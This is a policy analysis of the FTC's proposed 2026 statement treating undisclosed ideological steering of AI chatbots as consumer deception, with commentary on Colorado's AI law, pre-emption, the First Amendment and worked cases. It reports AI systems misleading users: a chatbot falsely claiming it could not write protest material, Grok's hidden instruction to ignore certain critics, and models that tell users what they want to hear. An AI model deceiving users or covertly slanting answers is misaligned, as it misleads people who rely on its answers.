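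In March 2026 the think tank TechFreedom (2026) wrote to the FTC asking for a public comment period before the agency issued a policy statement. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) wrongly says the agency issued the statement that month. The FTC released a draft of the statement on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July, and the public had until 31 July to comment.

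A policy statement tells companies how an agency reads the law, but creates no new duties. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), describes policy statements as normally the least binding kind of guidance and finds it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one. If the FTC sued a company, it would still have to persuade a judge that Section 5 itself forbids what the company did.

### The argument in steps

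The FTC has used the same basic test for deception since the 1980s. A company deceives consumers if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable person, and the matter is "material", meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The agency has already applied this test to AI companies that made false claims about what their products could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer.

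The new proposal concerns the aims that a developer builds into a model. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) both go through the FTC's reasoning, which has five steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
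2. Customers rely on this. The FTC cites a figure, which a Forbes column took from Anthropic research, that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
3. A company steers its system towards some other aim without telling them. It might train a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. The hidden aim matters to customers, who may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised or act on answers that are worse by design.
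5. The company has therefore probably violated Section 5, whatever its motive.

The FTC doesn't count hallucinations, wrong answers that result from the limits of the technology, as deception. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC also accepts that systems balance accuracy with aims such as brevity and clarity. In footnote 40, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect and limits that companies impose for cybersecurity.

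The FTC admits in another footnote that the line on bias "may be difficult to draw". It says only that forcing a system to put "a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it. Read literally, that standard would not cover a company that ranked ideology second to another goal.

### What a company could disclose

A company could keep steering its chatbot if it told customers clearly enough. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the FTC's summary, in which the agency asks companies to make clear when they put other aims ahead of what customers requested or would expect. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The further a chatbot departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

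Suppose a company trains its chatbot to favour stricter gun laws. A notice that the chatbot "balances several values" would be too vague. It would probably be enough to say beside each relevant answer that the company designed the chatbot to support gun control. A company such as Anthropic is a harder case, because it sets out its models' values in a long public document that few customers will read. The FTC could treat that document as adequate disclosure or as fine print, and Steptoe notes that the agency gives little guidance on which disclosures would be sufficient.

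### Why the FTC names Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes these as systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law. Colorado's legislators then replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

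The FTC reasons that a company could be liable in Colorado if its system produces unequal results for different groups, so the company might distort accurate outputs to protect itself. If it still advertised the system as accurate, it would be deceiving its customers. A state can't make a company break federal law, so federal law would override Colorado's wherever the two conflict, which lawyers call implied pre-emption. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado appeared to be coercing companies into advancing the state's "ideological objectives".

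Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy-planning office from 2018 to 2021, identifies a flaw in this argument in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026). He points out that, by the FTC's own account, a company that discloses its aims isn't deceiving anyone. It can therefore adjust its system to comply with Colorado's law, tell its customers, and obey both laws. This objection seems to defeat any claim that obeying both is impossible. The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law is an obstacle to Section 5's purpose, but an inconvenient disclosure is a weak obstacle.

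The Colorado law also has very little to do with political slant, and a company could comply with it without changing what its chatbot tells people about an election. According to the three digital-rights groups, the law covers tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care, and excludes systems that developers don't intend for such uses. It requires documentation and notices, and determines who is at fault when someone sues under existing discrimination law.

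A policy statement also cannot displace a state law. The ACLU notes that courts decide such conflicts themselves, one specific law at a time. As a precedent, the digital-rights groups cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt in 2008 to enforce the principles in its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement gives an agency no authority that Congress hasn't given it. In its own comment, the privacy group EPIC (2026) cites an earlier article that urged states to persist with their own AI laws.

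The FTC has a strong case for the narrower claim that a company can't excuse lying to its customers by saying that a state law made it change its product. Sayyed proposes replacing the whole pre-emption argument with a sentence making that claim, which the digital-rights groups don't dispute.

### Whether the companies promised neutrality

Consumer and civil-rights groups mostly want the FTC to drop the proposal. Consumer Federation of America (2026) asks for its complete withdrawal and accuses the agency of aligning itself with a political agenda. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organisations, also asks for withdrawal. The FTC's starting point has some support. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a national-security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a matter of consumer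 protection because so many people now get information through them.

Sayyed's comment is the most useful because he accepts much of the theory. He agrees that Section 5 covers AI products, that a company's motive doesn't excuse deception, and that fine print can't cure a misleading headline. But he doubts that the advertising makes the promise the FTC says it does. The FTC relies partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Under the agency's 1983 policy on deception, these look like puffery, meaning vague boasts that consumers don't take literally. Where an implied promise isn't clear from the advertisement, the policy calls for evidence of how consumers understand it, such as surveys.

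The companies also promise different things. As the digital-rights groups point out, "safe, accurate, and secure" is a different offer from "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", and customers can choose between them. The FTC treats these slogans as a single promise made by the whole industry.

Szóka and colleagues compare chatbots with encyclopedias. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised scholarly impartiality, free of political, governmental or religious bias, a stronger promise than any AI company's slogan makes. The FTC sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods, but never over biased entries. This history fits their wider argument that policing a promise of objectivity means judging content.

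That argument holds for slogans but not for every promise. An investigator could test much of OpenAI's pledge about ChatGPT's system messages by reading the messages and the discussions that led to them, without grading any of the chatbot's answers. OpenAI might reply that hardly any customers have read the pledge, so it can't have misled them. Still, the pledge is a far better basis for a case than the slogan "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed recommends limiting the theory to claims of this kind, such as claims that a system followed a stated constraint, used the sources the company named, or avoided particular data.

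### What customers expect

The 90% figure shows that people trust chatbots, but it doesn't show what they think the developers are aiming for. Someone might accept an answer unchecked and still assume that the company had weighed accuracy against safety and the law. The FTC concedes that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that customers often expect this. It therefore needs to show which hidden aims would surprise customers, and it cites no survey on this question.

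Its critics don't have good evidence either. The ACLU argues that customers expect companies to guard against discrimination, and cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said AI systems should treat people fairly. But that survey measured what people want rather than what they expect, and it wasn't done in the US. A simple survey of American chatbot users could settle much of this. Sayyed notes that the FTC can also demand information from companies, and could have used that power to find out what they promise and whether any secret steering happens.

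He also doubts that the FTC can assume materiality. Under the 1983 policy, the agency should be cautious about alleging deception over cheap products that people use often and can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints customers will lose them. Chatbots are cheap, and people constantly compare them. But slant is harder to judge than the quality of an everyday product like soap, and many participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment didn't notice it.

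Velez and colleagues' experiment is more awkward for the FTC, because hidden arguments barely affected how much people used the chatbot. However, nobody had told the participants about the secret instructions. The legal question is what customers would do if they knew, and an experiment could test that by telling half the participants.

### Accuracy and steering

The law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three picked Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) uses this example to attack the FTC's test, which asks whether a company intentionally designed its system to produce a "worse output" to serve some other aim. Neither list is clearly worse than the other.

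This objection rules out the test for opinions, advice and most writing, but not for plain facts, such as how many days of early voting a law allows. Sayyed makes roughly the same distinction. He argues that for a question about a marriage or a disputed piece of history, the FTC has no "best output" to compare with the chatbot's answer.

Preference training raises a harder problem, because every developer uses it to change what a model says. Before this training, a model tends to ramble and mirror whatever its training text contains. ZwillGen therefore describes all AI design as "steering". Its best example is a model that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Training the model to resist that tendency could be seen as overriding users' wishes or as making its answers more accurate. Someone also has to choose how readily a model guesses when it is unsure, since more guessing gives users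 both more answers and more mistakes.

A company can still be at fault for slanting a model, even though there is no neutral starting point. To show this, an investigator needs only the model before and after a change and the company's reasons for making it. Grok's short-lived instruction to disregard certain critics of Elon Musk and Donald Trump had an obvious political effect, and anyone at xAI could have tested the chatbot with and without it. An email in which a company told graders to reward one party's wording would be similar evidence about preference training.

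If most of a model's graders happened to share the same politics, the model could learn a slant that nobody at the company had chosen. The FTC's theory would not cover that slant, because it covers only deliberate design. It is unclear how the theory would apply if the company later measured the slant and decided to leave it alone. That may be the most common situation, since several developers now test for slant and release models that still show some.

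The FTC offers very little evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, its main evidence is a single Fox News story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He says the agency should hold itself to a standard similar to the one it sets for advertisers, who must have a reasonable basis for their claims. The documented changes to Grok's instructions would have been a better example.

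### Whether bias safeguards reduce accuracy

The FTC treats "equity" as competing with accuracy, and many commenters dispute this. Early facial-recognition systems worked well on white men and badly on women and people with darker skin, because developers had trained them mostly on white men's faces. Correcting that made the systems more accurate overall. ZwillGen gives this example, as does Beaudet for the Digital Chamber, an industry group whose members already test for such bias. The ACLU adds a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates because men searched for jobs more aggressively, a behavior unrelated to their qualifications. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that more than a decade of research contradicts the FTC.

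In all these examples, the model was making mistakes about one group. A different kind of safeguard, which makes results equal across groups, can reduce accuracy. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in one group and 60 in the other would repay a loan. A perfect model would approve those 140 people. If a rule requires it to approve the same number from each group, it must make at least 20 wrong decisions, so its accuracy falls from 100% to at most 90%. A society might have good reasons to accept that loss of accuracy, such as past discrimination that left one group poorer.

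Gemini's inaccurate images of Nazis may be a real example of a safeguard against bias making outputs less accurate. The FTC is right that this can happen but wrong to treat it as the normal result. Colorado is also a poor example for the FTC, because the state's revised law, as the digital-rights groups describe it, has no equal-approval rule like the one in the lending example.

### The First Amendment

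Even if the FTC proved every step of its theory, the First Amendment could still block its case. The main obstacle is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about a Texas law that limited how social networks moderate posts. The Court said that choosing which posts to show is a form of expression, and that the government may not "un-bias" private speech it considers skewed. The ACLU relies on this decision when it compares a developer's rules to a moderation policy. The digital-rights groups add that users have their own right to receive the answers, whether or not an official thinks they are true.

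This is probably right about political answers, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. Sayyed cites a separate opinion in the same case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open how far the Constitution protects choices that a company hands over to an AI model.

The FTC's best reply is that the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. It could say that it wants to punish a false claim about the product, not the answers themselves. Szóka and colleagues describe two cases that show the scope of this argument. In 1967 the FTC acted against Rodale Press for advertising that readers of its health encyclopedia would be able to prevent most illnesses, but it did not judge the book's contents. In a later case against Agora Financial over a book on diabetes, a court declined to assess the book's medical advice but found two misrepresentations in its advertising.

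By that logic, the FTC could punish a company for falsely advertising that it never adjusts political answers at its owner's request. It would have much more trouble with "truth-seeking", because it could disprove that only by grading what the chatbot says. (The commenters seem to disagree about whether motive matters, but they are discussing different questions. Sayyed means that a good motive doesn't excuse a lie. Szóka and colleagues mean that speech without an economic motive isn't commercial speech, so the FTC has no power over it.)

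Mandatory disclosure falls under a separate rule, which generally lets the government require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. A statement that the company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither, and most developers would deny that it describes them. Sayyed thinks the problem would disappear if companies could describe their aims factually and in their own words. The digital-rights groups suggest requiring developers to publish their system prompts. These already exist, so publishing them wouldn't force anyone to profess a belief. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants favoured some openness of this kind. Publishing system prompts would have revealed Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, but it wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training.

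The FTC's choice of examples may hurt it most in court. They include "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", and Sayyed finds that they all concern left-leaning slant. The digital-rights groups say the FTC has taken no action against xAI over Grok's claims about "white genocide" or its antisemitic posts, and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after the posts. A neutral rule against secret steering would cover Grok at least as clearly as any chatbot the FTC mentions. A judge could therefore take the omission as a sign that the agency objects to a viewpoint, even if the FTC answers that most examples will lean left because most chatbots do.

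The statement could influence companies without reaching a judge. An FTC investigation is expensive, as NewsGuard found, and a cautious company might soften its chatbot's answers to avoid one. The digital-rights groups cite a 1963 decision in which the Supreme Court held that a state commission's informal threats could amount to unlawful censorship of books, even though its notices had no legal force.

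### Three cases

**A slanted answer on voter ID.** Grok sided with voter ID laws in both of Forum AI's paired prompts. xAI advertises Grok as truth-seeking, but whether such laws protect democracy is largely a matter of opinion, and under its 1983 policy the FTC generally does not act against opinions. The FTC would also have to prove that xAI designed the slant. ChatGPT agreed with both prompts, which is a serious fault but does not suggest an ideology.

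The FTC would have a better case if a chatbot falsely told people that voter impersonation is common, and internal messages showed that the company had trained it to say so with the hidden aim of helping one party. Even then, the agency would be wise to base its case on a promise the company had broken, because the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

An undeserved low rating for a right-leaning outlet would not be enough on its own to show deception, because a rating is an opinion and the ACLU regards the choice of sources as editorial judgment. The FTC would need something like a company that advertised ranking sources only by relevance while keeping a secret list of outlets to demote. Investigators could find that list without deciding whether the outlets deserved to be on it. The theory would pose little risk to a company that disclosed beside its results that it used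 reliability ratings.

In 2013 the FTC told search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. The same reasoning might apply to a chatbot that favoured news outlets its owner had undisclosed commercial deals with.

A company hides less when its chatbot refuses to summarise an article than when it gives a slanted answer, because the user can see the refusal, though she may not know the reason for it. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's examples of steering include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. A secret rule against summarising one newspaper would fit that description, and footnote 40 wouldn't excuse it, because the First Amendment protects ordinary news articles. Sayyed objects to the footnote itself, arguing that a customer whose request fails because of an undisclosed safety rule has been steered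 away from her aim just as much as one who gets a slanted answer.

Most of the known failures have other explanations. The FTC would probably treat ChatGPT's denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture as a limit of the technology. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude falsely claimed that it couldn't write protest material about any leader, which is closer to ordinary deception. But the FTC would have to show that Anthropic designed Claude to mislead people about this, and nothing in the Board's results suggests that it did.

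### Where the proposal stands

As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version of its policy statement. *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), from the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert, records that the consultation ended on 31 July, when the agency began processing the comments. A wider FTC probe of AI companies, reported on 30 September, concerns the risks of their products and is separate from the proposal on ideological steering.

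The agency can sue without a final statement, because Section 5 already applies to AI companies. A final statement wouldn't bind the courts. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges don't have to defer to an agency's interpretation of laws such as Section 5.
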